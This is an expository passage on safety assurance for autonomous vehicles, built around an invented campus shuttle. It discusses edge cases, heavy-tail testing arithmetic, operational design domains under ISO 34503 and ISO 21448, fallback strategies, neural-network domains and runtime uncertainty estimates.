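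Developers still have no complete remedy for these doubts. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe gaps that developers would have to close before AI-based autonomous systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose several extensions to the usual methods, but claim only that combining these may help reduce the gaps.

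### How much of the difficulty comes from AI

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of this difficulty would exist without machine learning. They are responding to, among others, the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee, or V-model, is a development process in which engineers refine requirements into a design and then test each level of the design against its requirements. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open environment breaks it too, because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet in its lifetime, whatever technology they use.

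They separate the difficulties specific to AI from those that any system in an open environment faces. Every such system needs a careful definition of the conditions it may encounter. AI adds questions about the labels in a dataset and about how well the data cover those conditions. It also adds the problems that engineers cannot follow a large model's inner workings and that a slight change in the model's input can change its output a great deal.

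If the shuttle's developers replaced the learned detector with hand-written rules for interpreting a laser scan, they would no longer need to ask whether the training pictures included enough winter coats. The rule writers would still have to think of winter coats, though, and the steward, the delivery robots and the wet leaves would cause as much trouble as before.

*The Safety of Autonomy* also traces the difficulty to several causes: complex environments, objectives that people have only partly defined or left implicit, and machine learning. But neither work measures how much each cause contributes, and the causes may not be fully separable. Nolte and colleagues concede that an open environment also makes it harder to show that training data are representative. It is still useful for developers to ask which cause dominates a particular doubt. Better data may settle a doubt about the shuttle's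 detector, but they will not make up for a missing specification of what a steward wants.

### Rare conditions, change, people, other systems and attackers

The simplest external factor is a condition that the system seldom or never met during development. Engineers often call this an edge case, a term that Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, applies to anything the training data under-represent, however common it is on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones. Yellow raincoats are not unusual, and the shuttle could encounter them because its ODD includes light rain.

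An edge case can also be an unusual combination of familiar things. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. At the fixed sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go, but at the worker's sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A system could be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and signs without learning this difference.

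Conditions also change after the developers finish their trials. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives three ways an assumption about the environment can become invalid: the environment changes, somebody adapts the system to a different task, or people learn from experience that they had misunderstood the environment. In the third case, the argument was weaker from the start than anybody realised. Burton and McDermid add that society's idea of a tolerable risk can change. A claim that the shuttle is "acceptably safe" could then become false even if its accident rate stayed the same.

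The system itself can cause some changes in its environment. In the trials, people may keep well clear of an unfamiliar driverless shuttle. A year later they expect it to stop, and some step out without looking. They may rely on the shuttle more if it stops more reliably. But at 30 km/h it needs about 7 metres to brake, so it cannot stop for somebody who steps out 5 metres ahead. The developers could not have observed people stepping out like this in the trials, because people start doing so only after they have seen the shuttle stop many times.

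The shuttle also depends on other systems. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled and held up traffic across the city. Waymo had by then claimed 100 million miles of driving without a human driver, but it had not trained the cars for a citywide power cut. Burton and McDermid use the term "systemic failure" for failures that come from interactions between a system's components or between the system and its environment. A standard analysis that considers the failure of one component at a time could easily miss them.

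A power cut like this also undermines calculations that treat failures as independent. Two shuttles that each stall once in 1,000 hours will rarely stall in the same hour by chance, but if both depend on the same traffic signals, they will stall together every time the power fails. The other system may have a safety case too, and Barrett and colleagues include in their checklist a reminder to make sure that the two cases do not rest on incompatible assumptions. For instance, the shuttle's developers might assume that the site's emergency plan keeps the road clear, while the emergency planners assume that vehicles will move out of the way.

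Attackers differ from all of these because they choose the conditions. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, shows a picture of a bus that an image-recognition network identifies correctly and an almost identical picture that it does not. If such an image appeared by chance once in a million hours, the developers might reasonably accept the risk. But an attacker who has found the image can print it and put it beside the road every morning. The frequency then depends on the attacker's motives and skill, and trials with ordinary traffic don't measure either.

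### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 gives engineers a way to organise the search for conditions like these. The standard deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from hazards that arise because a function is inadequate rather than because a part has failed. A condition that exposes such an inadequacy is a triggering condition. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

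| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | A pedestrian crosses at noon in dry weather | A pedestrian crosses while low sun shines into the camera |
| Unknown to the developers | Blossom blows across the road, and the detector correctly ignores it | A food van with mirrored sides parks by the crossing, and the detector takes a pedestrian for a reflection |

Engineers test and analyse the system to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then address them by changing the design or restricting the operating conditions. They can never show that no unknown hazardous scenario remains, so they have to argue that the system is unlikely enough to encounter one.

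In Assurance 2.0, developers can record a known hazardous scenario as a defeater, but an unknown one may mean that the case was never indefeasible.

Burton and McDermid object that the standard does not tell engineers how to set a numerical limit for unknown scenarios. They also think these scenarios will become harder to find as the work goes on. Engineers soon think of a hazard like low sun, but they find it difficult or impossible to predict one that depends on several states of the environment and the vehicle at once.

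They therefore want systems to be resilient as well as robust. A robust system copes with events that its designers foresaw, and a resilient one can absorb events that they did not. If the shuttle slowed to walking pace whenever the camera image looked unlike anything in its training data, it might be safe beside the mirrored van even though nobody had foreseen one. However, the shuttle would have to recognise that the image is unusual, and a reflection of an ordinary road may look ordinary.

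### The arithmetic of rare surprises

Unlikely scenarios can add up to a considerable risk when there are many of them. Suppose the shuttle could meet 1,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, each on average once in a million hours. Together they occur at a rate of

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000 per hour,

or one surprise every 1,000 hours. If the developers find and remove 100 kinds, 900 are left, and a surprise occurs every 1,000,000/900 ≈ 1,111 hours. They have fixed a hundred separate problems and extended the average interval by only 11%.

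Finding that many also takes a long time. If surprises occur at random, the chance that a particular kind has not yet appeared after T hours is e^(−T/1,000,000), so about 1,000 × e^(−T/1,000,000) of the 1,000 kinds are still undiscovered. That number falls to 900 after about 105,000 hours, which would take one shuttle running ten hours a day almost 29 years. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 693,000 hours. A fleet would accumulate these hours in fewer years, but it would also encounter more surprises per year.

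Koopman uses similar arithmetic to argue that there is a limit to what road testing can achieve. He imagines a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. In his first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The testers see only about 1% of the kinds, and after they fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

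The two cars start with the same rate of surprises, so the developers cannot tell from the rate alone which example they are in. The number of repeats gives some indication. If the developers fixed nothing until the end, they would record about 1,000 surprises in either programme. In the first, these would be the same 100 kinds occurring repeatedly, while in the second about 995 would be different and only about five would be repeats. The developers have to decide what counts as the same kind, though, and they could make the number of repeats look better by defining the kinds broadly.

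The second example has a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of rare events whose combined probability is too large to ignore. Koopman was cautious about heavy tails in 2018. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world, and wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. He is firmer in a more recent essay, where he says the industry will probably not solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future, because the world keeps changing and the number of edge cases is practically infinite.

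The argument depends on each fix removing only one kind of surprise. If a fix removed ten related kinds, a hundred fixes could remove all 1,000 of the shuttle's surprises. Some people in the industry expect something like this, though they do not address Koopman directly in their interviews with Tech Brew (2026). One says a system needs hundreds of millions of miles if it learns by rote, but far less data if it can reason about how people behave. Another says end-to-end AI, in which a single learned model handles the whole driving task, lets a vehicle find its way through scenarios it has never seen.

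This is the strongest objection to the heavy-tail argument, but the interviews contain claims rather than measurements. Mobileye's *driving the long tail*, a developer's own account, is less optimistic about end-to-end learning. It attributes slow progress partly to the long tail, because most training updates come from common scenes that teach the model little. Koopman adds that a fix may not even remove the kind of surprise it was meant for. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

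Some evidence also suggests that the tail of rare events is more regular than it looks. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a formula with only one or two parameters closely fits the frequency of risky driving behaviour, including rare safety-critical events, in several datasets of human and automated driving. If that holds elsewhere, developers might estimate how often extreme behaviour will occur without waiting to observe it. But the formula describes how often drivers take risks, so it does not help developers identify unusual objects such as a mirrored van. A power law is also a standard example of a heavy tail, so the finding makes the frequency of extreme behaviour more predictable but does not reduce it.

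Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest a different argument. A company could monitor its vehicles closely, report unusual situations, and respond to each near miss before a similar situation causes an accident. It would then argue that an accident from an unhandled edge case is sufficiently unlikely. This argument too depends heavily on what counts as "similar". Suppose one in a hundred of the shuttle's surprises injures somebody, so the developers can expect about a hundred surprises before the first injury. If there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of surprise, that injury would come from a kind that had never appeared before about nine times in ten. Responding to near misses therefore does little to prevent that first injury unless the developers can learn from one kind of surprise how to prevent others.

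Koopman and colleagues also warn that such an argument must cover edge cases that many vehicles meet at once. Suppose a hundred shuttles share a remote assistant, a person who helps a vehicle when it does not know what to do. If each shuttle meets a surprise every 1,000 hours, the assistant can expect about one call every ten hours. But in a power cut, a hundred calls could arrive within a few minutes.

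## How an operational design domain limits what the argument claims

Developers cannot foresee every surprise in an open environment, but they can use the ODD to choose which part of it the vehicle enters. This removes some contextual doubt. For example, snow matters less to the shuttle's safety case if the shuttle does not run in snow. The developers then have to show that they have described the operating conditions properly and that the shuttle stays within them.

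### What an ODD specifies

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the main standard on writing an ODD for road vehicles, sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as junctions, signs and the road surface. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity (the vehicle's data links). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard has no chapter on time of day, but it mentions time-of-day restrictions when it defines an operational domain, so developers can state hours directly or set a minimum light level.

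ISO's catalogue lists the first edition of its standard, from August 2023, as the published version. The British specification PAS 1883, published in 2020, informed its content. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to using the ISO standard. In *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, BSI set a scope for the revision that includes worked examples of wind and rainfall, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. Neither the ISO standard nor the guide sets requirements for monitoring operating conditions while a vehicle drives, so manufacturers have to justify their own methods in the safety case.

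An ODD for the shuttle could look like this, with invented limits:

| Part of the ODD | Conditions in which the shuttle may run |
|---|---|
| Scenery | The fixed route through the business park, on tarmac, with slopes of up to 8% and no roadworks |
| Weather | Dry, or rain of up to 2.5 mm per hour; no snow; air temperature of at least 4 °C |
| Particles | Visibility of at least 200 metres in fog or smoke |
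| Light and time | Weekdays from 7 am to 7 pm, while natural light is at least 400 lux, roughly the level at sunset on a clear day |
| Connectivity | A working data link to the remote assistant |
| Traffic | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars and delivery vans |
| The shuttle | A speed of no more than 30 km/h |

ISO wants people to define an ODD objectively to avoid misunderstandings, so the table defines "light rain" with a number. Without one, a groundsman and an engineer could disagree about whether a particular shower is light.

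ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where people will actually use the vehicle. The shuttle's target domain is the business park all year round, including snowy days. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur there. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) objects that ISO's list of headings, though called an ODD taxonomy, describes the operational domain. The objection has some force, because rain is a feature of the business park, and only the limit of 2.5 mm per hour is a decision about the shuttle. But the same headings can serve for both descriptions, and developers who fill them in for each can see which conditions in the park fall outside the ODD.

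Aviation has borrowed the idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD for an "AI/ML constituent", a part of a larger system that contains a machine-learning model. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that SAE's definition applies to the whole system, and that EASA changed it because it needed to set requirements for the data used in training and operation. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) defines ODDs at both levels for a system that detects objects such as drones and birds. The engineers used operational scenarios from domain experts to write an ODD for the whole system, with attributes such as the sun's position and the type of drone. They then refined it for the model and its associated processing.

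### From "safe" to "safe given these conditions"

An ODD turns the shuttle's top claim into a conditional:

conditions within the ODD → acceptably safe.

In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. So if the operational design domain excludes snow, a shuttle could drive on through a snowstorm and hit somebody without contradicting the safety claim.

A safety case therefore has to cover operation both inside and outside the domain. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (version 1.1, July 2026), Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues start from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into a claim that it is safe within its defined operating context and a claim that it remains sufficiently safe outside that context. The guidance uses the term "operational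 domain model" for any autonomous system, and treats "ODD" as the usual name for the same thing for cars.

In practice, the developers have four things to argue, and each can leave a doubt:

| What the developers argue | Doubt that can remain | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| The description omits nothing that matters | Deductiveness: a condition that affects safety is missing | The ODD limits rainfall but not the water that stays on the road afterwards |
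| The evidence covers the domain | Evidential: the trials under-represent some conditions | Few trials took place close to the light limit |
| The shuttle stays inside, or notices when it leaves | Evidential if the sensor tests are weak, interior if a reading may not indicate the real condition | The rain sensor sits under a ledge and reads low |
| The shuttle behaves tolerably outside | Deductiveness: the developers overlooked a situation | The shuttle makes its "safe" stop on a road that is flooding |

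Some definitions of an ODD make the first of these arguments easy to miss. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, collects six definitions in use. One of them defines the ODD as the domain over which an automated vehicle can operate safely. If the developers adopt it, "safe inside the ODD" is true by definition, and nobody can test it. The only remaining doubt is whether the limits in the written description are the right ones.

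### Whether the description omits anything that matters

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to show that the model includes every element of the surroundings that could affect safe operation, and specifies each in enough detail. A model that lists only "walls" and "doors" may not be detailed enough, because some laser scanners cannot detect translucent ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, the researchers want children and adults listed as separate elements, because the difference affects safety.

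But adding detail quickly increases the number of combinations of conditions to consider. If each of the seven rows in the shuttle's ODD had four levels, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and dividing pedestrians into adults and children would double that number. Osborne and Hawkins call this a state explosion and recommend starting with a rough description, then adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters.

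Moisture is one of their examples. At the start, the analysts do not know whether to describe rainfall, water on the ground or drops on a camera lens, because that depends on which camera the designers choose and how well the tyres grip. Once these are known, rainfall may turn out to be the wrong thing to describe, since a burst pipe can make the road just as slippery when it has not rained.

The approach keeps the model small, but it relies on the analysis to expose each gap. If nobody asks about standing water, the model will omit it. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a gap spreads from missing knowledge to an incomplete specification, and then to incomplete tests. The tests cannot reveal the gap because the developers derived them from the same specification.

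Even a complete list of conditions leaves out what happens in them. A scenario adds a sequence of events, such as a cyclist who overtakes the shuttle and then brakes. Nobody can list every scenario for an open environment, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experienced people from several backgrounds review the scenario list, using simulations to make sure they picture each scenario correctly. They also suggest checking the list against data from vehicles in service. This last check is the strongest because it doesn't rely on what people can imagine, but it can only reveal scenarios that have already occurred.

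### Whether the evidence covers the domain, and how often each part of it occurs

ISO requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. They cannot test everything, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires only that the tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Carmakers often use classification trees to do this, dividing the possible inputs into classes so that engineers can select combinations to test. The paper argues that an ODD is too complex for a tree and needs more general models.

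Even if every condition is covered, the average still depends on how often each one occurs (the operating profile), as the umbrella example showed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases a learned component's performance requirements on the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs, and calls for a well-defined and validated ODD from which developers can sample their data. An ODD that lists only limits does not provide this distribution. For example, "up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour" can describe both a desert and Manchester, even though it rains far more often in Manchester.

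Suppose the shuttle harms a pedestrian at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour by day and 10⁻⁶ per hour at dusk, when the light is poor but still above the limit. In its first year it spends 95% of its hours in good light and 5% at dusk, so the average rate is

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The tenants then ask for fewer trips at midday and more when people are going home. The mix becomes 70% and 30%, and the average rises to

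0.70 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.30 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The risk is now about two and a half times as high, and a monitor that checks only the limits of the ODD would report nothing unusual. Whoever caused the increase was probably revising a timetable and had no reason to think about safety.

Developers can guard against this by making the profile part of the claim. If the acceptable average were 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the share of hours at dusk, q, would have to satisfy

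(1 − q) × 10⁻⁷ + q × 10⁻⁶ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷,

which gives q ≤ 1/9, or about 11%. The operator would then know how many late trips to allow. A stricter choice is to require an acceptable rate in every condition separately, so that no change of mix can cause trouble. Here the shuttle would fail at dusk, and the developers would have to improve it or raise the light limit.

### Whether the shuttle notices that it is leaving

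A vehicle can leave its ODD without moving if the weather changes. Hawkins and colleagues mention a car that encounters a flash flood it could not have predicted, and a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As rain turns to sleet and then to snow, there is no clear point at which the robot should stop.

Often a vehicle cannot measure the condition that defines its ODD boundary and has to use a proxy. In one of the York examples, a car's ODD sets a maximum rain intensity, but the car's only rain sensor belongs to its automatic windscreen wipers. The car therefore treats the point at which the wipers switch to rapid as the boundary. This is acceptable in the example because the wipers switch at a lower intensity than the ODD's maximum. The developers are still inferring rain intensity from wiper speed, and an assessor could ask whether spray from a lorry, or a worn sensor, would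 make that inference wrong.

The stopping threshold needs a margin for sensor error. Suppose the shuttle's rain sensor can read up to 20% too low. When the true rainfall reaches the limit of 2.5 mm per hour, the sensor may show only 2.0, so the shuttle has to begin its stop at a reading of 2.0. Rainfall also fluctuates, and a shuttle that restarted at 1.9 could stop and start every few seconds. The developers might make it wait until the reading has stayed below 1.5 for ten minutes. Engineers call this use of different thresholds for stopping and restarting hysteresis.

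Delay is another problem. If the sensor averages its readings over a minute, the shuttle could travel 500 metres at full speed in a downpour before reacting. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine the vehicle as it approaches and crosses the boundary in each direction, and to check whether it could recognise the boundary too early, too late, mistakenly or not at all. They warn that tests alone may not be enough when many conditions interact, because tests can only sample a complicated boundary. Developers may also need simulation and analysis.

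Some operational design domains have gaps within their range. The York guidance describes a medical system that looks for tumours in scans of patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those are the ages in its training data. Hospital staff could easily remember this as "40 to 85" and use the system on a 55-year-old. Checking the patient's age is simple, but somebody has to build the check.

### Whether it behaves tolerably outside

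Once the shuttle has recognised that it is outside its operational design domain, it needs a safe response. ISO calls the action that takes a vehicle to a minimal risk condition a minimal risk manoeuvre. For the shuttle, that condition normally means being stopped at the side of the road. The York guidance calls more broadly for a minimum risk strategy. Sometimes the best strategy is to return to the domain, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises. A car that is outside its domain because of a storm cannot stop the storm, so it needs another strategy. A drone blown out to sea should not make its usual emergency landing.

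The developers must describe the surroundings outside the ODD before choosing a strategy, and Hawkins and colleagues admit that people can analyse only the aspects they can imagine. They suggest a table of the differences between conditions inside and outside the ODD, though there may be few. A slightly heavier shower changes little for the shuttle, but ice changes both its braking distance and where it can stop safely.

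Handing control to a person is a popular strategy with well-known problems. The guidance cites evidence that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering after taking over. At 30 km/h, the shuttle would cover about 290 metres in that time. People also monitor machines badly when nothing happens for hours, and they lose skills that they seldom practise. Handovers are most likely in unusual situations, when those skills matter most. A person may also intervene when the vehicle is behaving safely and make matters worse.

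The safety case also needs an argument for the return to service. Hawkins and colleagues describe four states, defined by whether the vehicle is inside or outside its operating domain and whether it is driving autonomously. They regard a switch from manual to autonomous driving outside the domain as a system error that should never happen. The remote assistant could cause this error by pressing "resume" after seeing a gap in the clouds on the screen, while the rain at the far end of the route is still too heavy.

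### How much the time outside contributes

Let f be the share of operating hours that the vehicle spends outside its ODD. If the rate of harm is r_in inside and r_out outside, the overall rate is

r = (1 − f) × r_in + f × r_out.

Suppose a vehicle causes one harm per 10 million hours inside its ODD and one per 10,000 hours outside. Then r_in is 10⁻⁷ and r_out is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as high.

| Share of hours outside | Overall rate per hour | Compared with never leaving | Share of harms that occur outside |
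|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 | 91% |

A shuttle that runs for 3,000 hours a year would double its risk by operating outside its ODD for three of those hours. Thirty hours outside would make the risk eleven times as high. Eliminating all harm inside the ODD would then lower the total by only 9%, so improving the detector for good weather would hardly change the result.

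The calculation treats all hours outside the ODD as equally dangerous, but they are not if the fallback works. Suppose conditions are outside the ODD for 1% of the operating hours, but the shuttle detects this promptly and spends nine tenths of that time parked somewhere as safe as its normal route. Only 0.1% of its hours then carry the high rate, so detecting the exit and stopping safely cut the overall rate by a factor of more than five, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁷.

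The weak point is r_out, which may dominate the total. Developers know least about it because they collect most of their data inside the ODD and try not to put the vehicle outside it. ISO says it is important to test scenarios outside the ODD to make sure that people do not misuse the system there. Such tests can show whether the shuttle stops when it should, but they provide less evidence about how often it would hurt somebody if it failed to stop. Developers have to estimate that through simulation or judgement.

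### What a narrower ODD gains and costs

Most simply, a narrower ODD leaves the developers with less to prove. If they raise the light limit so that the shuttle never runs at dusk, the average rate in the first-year timetable falls from 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and they don't need to collect footage of pedestrians in poor light. A change of timetable can no longer raise the risk in the way described above. A small business park is also easier to survey than a town.

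However, narrowing the ODD makes the service less useful. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* recommends an ODD as close as possible to the target operational domain, partly because a system has to be switched off outside its ODD. If the shuttle stops running at dusk, people may walk along the dark road or drive instead. The shuttle's safety case does not include their risk, even though narrowing the ODD affected that risk.

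A narrower ODD can even raise the vehicle's own risk, because conditions will cross the boundary more often. Suppose the developers exclude all rain. The rate inside falls by half, to 0.5 × 10⁻⁷, but every shower now counts as an exit, and the share of hours that the shuttle spends driving outside doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the rate outside stayed the same, the total would be

0.998 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.002 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

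compared with 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ before. This overstates the effect, because light rain is one of the milder conditions outside and would lower the average r_out. Each exit does involve a stop or a handover, though, and these have risks of their own. The York guidance has the example of a ship that may steer itself only where a channel is wide enough. On a waterway of varying width, it would keep handing control to the crew and taking it back.

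An exclusion also helps only if someone can enforce it. If the developers wrote "no children" into the ODD, the first sub-claim would be easier to support on paper. But the shuttle cannot prevent a parent from bringing a child to the office, and it may not recognise that it should stop.

Developers can define a smaller domain in which a vehicle keeps running with restrictions when it can't operate normally, instead of stopping. Osborne and Hawkins call this a reduced operational domain model. Earlier work restricted a vehicle's domain after a fault in the vehicle, and they extend this to changes in the surroundings and to combinations of the two. In heavier rain, the shuttle could continue at 10 km/h, where it needs less than a metre to brake instead of 7. The developers would need separate evidence to support the claim about this slower operation.

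### Whether a neural network has the same domain

All of this assumes that the conditions people use to describe a domain are the ones that matter to the detector. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, dispute this assumption. Engineers can build a physical component for a certain temperature range and use a thermometer to tell when it is too hot. A human operator understands the surroundings roughly as the designers do. A neural network, however, receives arrays of numbers, and nothing guarantees that it groups them by rain, daylight or the presence of children.

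Ryan and McDermid show a picture of street art on a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. They also point to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept reclassifying her and lost track of where she was heading. They argue that a tighter ODD, more edge cases and more training data would at best "plug a few more holes", and might give developers a false sense of confidence.

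Their remedy is to examine the trained network to find out which inputs it can handle. Engineers would translate the result into terms that a safety analysis can use, then look for a way to mitigate each gap elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to address it, since retraining can create new gaps and force them to repeat the safety work. The vehicle would then monitor for the network's real limits, which may not include fog even though people find fog difficult.

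Nobody has shown that this is possible at the required scale. Ryan and McDermid's short position paper contains no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. The translation is the hardest part. If developers learned through interrogation that the shuttle's detector fails on a certain pattern of pixels, they would still have to work out whether the pattern is a raincoat, a reflection or something that has no name.

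Later work has addressed the objection in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a trained model as an approximation of the ODD, which leaves two kinds of gap within the ODD. The model does not adequately cover some parts of the ODD, and in other parts it makes errors because of its structure or training. If a traffic-sign detector built for Europe has failed to learn a European sign, that sign is still inside the ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, and no limit on rain or light will reveal the problem.

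The paper recommends out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data. This should help with the parts of the ODD that the model does not cover, but it seems less suited to the sign that the model failed to learn, because that sign may look just like the training examples. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* similarly distinguishes inputs within the ODD from inputs that fit the distribution considered during training, and calls for the system to ensure that the learned component receives only inputs that meet both conditions.

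*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to aircraft landing by camera, also argues that the limits of a system do not always match the limits of the data that matter to a model. It adds that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the domain well, which makes a precise ODD hard for them to write. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the conditions from data instead of starting from a written description.

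The written ODD is still useful, because people need it to decide where the shuttle may run and a regulator cannot enforce a limit on pixel patterns. But the objection weakens the argument that the evidence covers the domain. Passing trials in every combination of rain and light shows that the detector worked on the scenes in those trials. The developers need further reasons to believe it will work on other scenes under the same conditions.

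### Adding the ODD to a runtime estimate of uncertainty

One way to connect the two descriptions is to combine the conditions around a vehicle with the network's uncertainty while the vehicle drives. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), from the German research institute fortiss, applies this approach to automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and it parks itself. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while it is moving.

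They first drew a graph of the car's abilities and the conditions on which each one depends. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. They then worked backwards from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian, using a fault tree to trace its causes to measurable conditions, and divided these into bands:

| Condition | Bands in the study |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light below 0.25 cm per hour, moderate up to 0.77, heavy above that |
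| Fog | Five levels of visibility, with boundaries at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 metres |
| Snow | Light if a lamp is visible from 1 km or more, moderate from 0.5 km, heavy below that |
| Speed | Low below 31 km/h, medium up to 60, high above that |

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance based a Bayesian network on the fault tree. This is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulations can refine them later. To include the detector's uncertainty, they use Monte Carlo Dropout, which runs a neural network repeatedly on the same image with different random parts switched off each time. Widely varying answers indicate high uncertainty. Other parts of the model represent how complete the training data are and how adequate the tests were. As the car drives, it updates the confidence score using the current conditions.

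In an invented example, the shuttle developers' tables put the probability that the detector performs adequately in light rain at 0.97 by day and 0.80 at dusk. If the light sensor fails, the network averages these figures over the operating profile. Under the old timetable, with 5% of hours at dusk, the average is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.96. Under the new one, with 30% of hours at dusk, it falls to 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 0.92, but the shuttle will keep reporting 0.96 unless someone updates the profile.

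Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used decision trees to refine the limits from simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules are strange. For one range of light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h. Another rule for the same range puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if rain is at most 1.84 cm per hour, so the two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in light rain. Two other rules put the car inside its ODD in heavy rain when the fog value is low and outside when it is high, which is backwards if the value is visibility in metres, as it is in their list of conditions.

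Such rules might reflect a real quirk of the detector, which would not surprise Ryan and McDermid. They might equally result from too few simulated drives, and the study does not report how many it used. It also measures a dataset's completeness by dividing the number of occurrences of relevant scenarios by the total number of samples, so a thousand near-identical pictures of one relevant scenario would score well.

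The demonstration ran the model in a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and changed the weather during the drive. The car calculated confidence scores from the weather, the type of road and its own speed. The study reports no accuracy figures and no comparison with an estimate that ignores these conditions, so it shows that the calculation can run during a drive but not that the scores are right. Testing this would require recording the scores over many drives and checking whether the detector misses more pedestrians when the score is low.

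## When a doubt becomes a stated assumption

An operational design domain keeps a vehicle out of conditions where its developers cannot vouch for its safety. It cannot ensure that the business park's owner will trim the hedges, and developers often handle such doubts by stating an assumption. That one sentence completes a branch of the safety argument that might otherwise need months of work, so assessors have good reason to ask whether the doubt should be recorded as an assumption.

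### An assumption or an unresolved defeater

Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether to record the deductiveness doubt about their two-fault system as an assumption or as an unresolved defeater. If the developers assume there will be no more than two faults, they attach a probability that the assumption is wrong, which lowers the calculated confidence in every claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer an unresolved defeater because it acknowledges the concern more explicitly.

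They give no further reason, but an invented example shows why it matters. If confidence in the top claim would otherwise be 97%, and the chance of a third fault is 1 in 1,000, the assumption lowers confidence to about 96.9%. A reader would hardly notice the change, and would not learn from it that a third fault could destroy the system. A defeater describes the problem in words, and somebody has to consider what a third fault would do before accepting it. It is also more honest than assuming there will never be a third fault, because the developers believe one is possible.

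Using a defeater, as Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, makes the doubt easier to see in the argument. But they leave residual doubts out when they calculate confidence in an argument, and assess them separately. The 97% would therefore not include the third fault, and a reader who looks only at that figure would be more likely to miss it.

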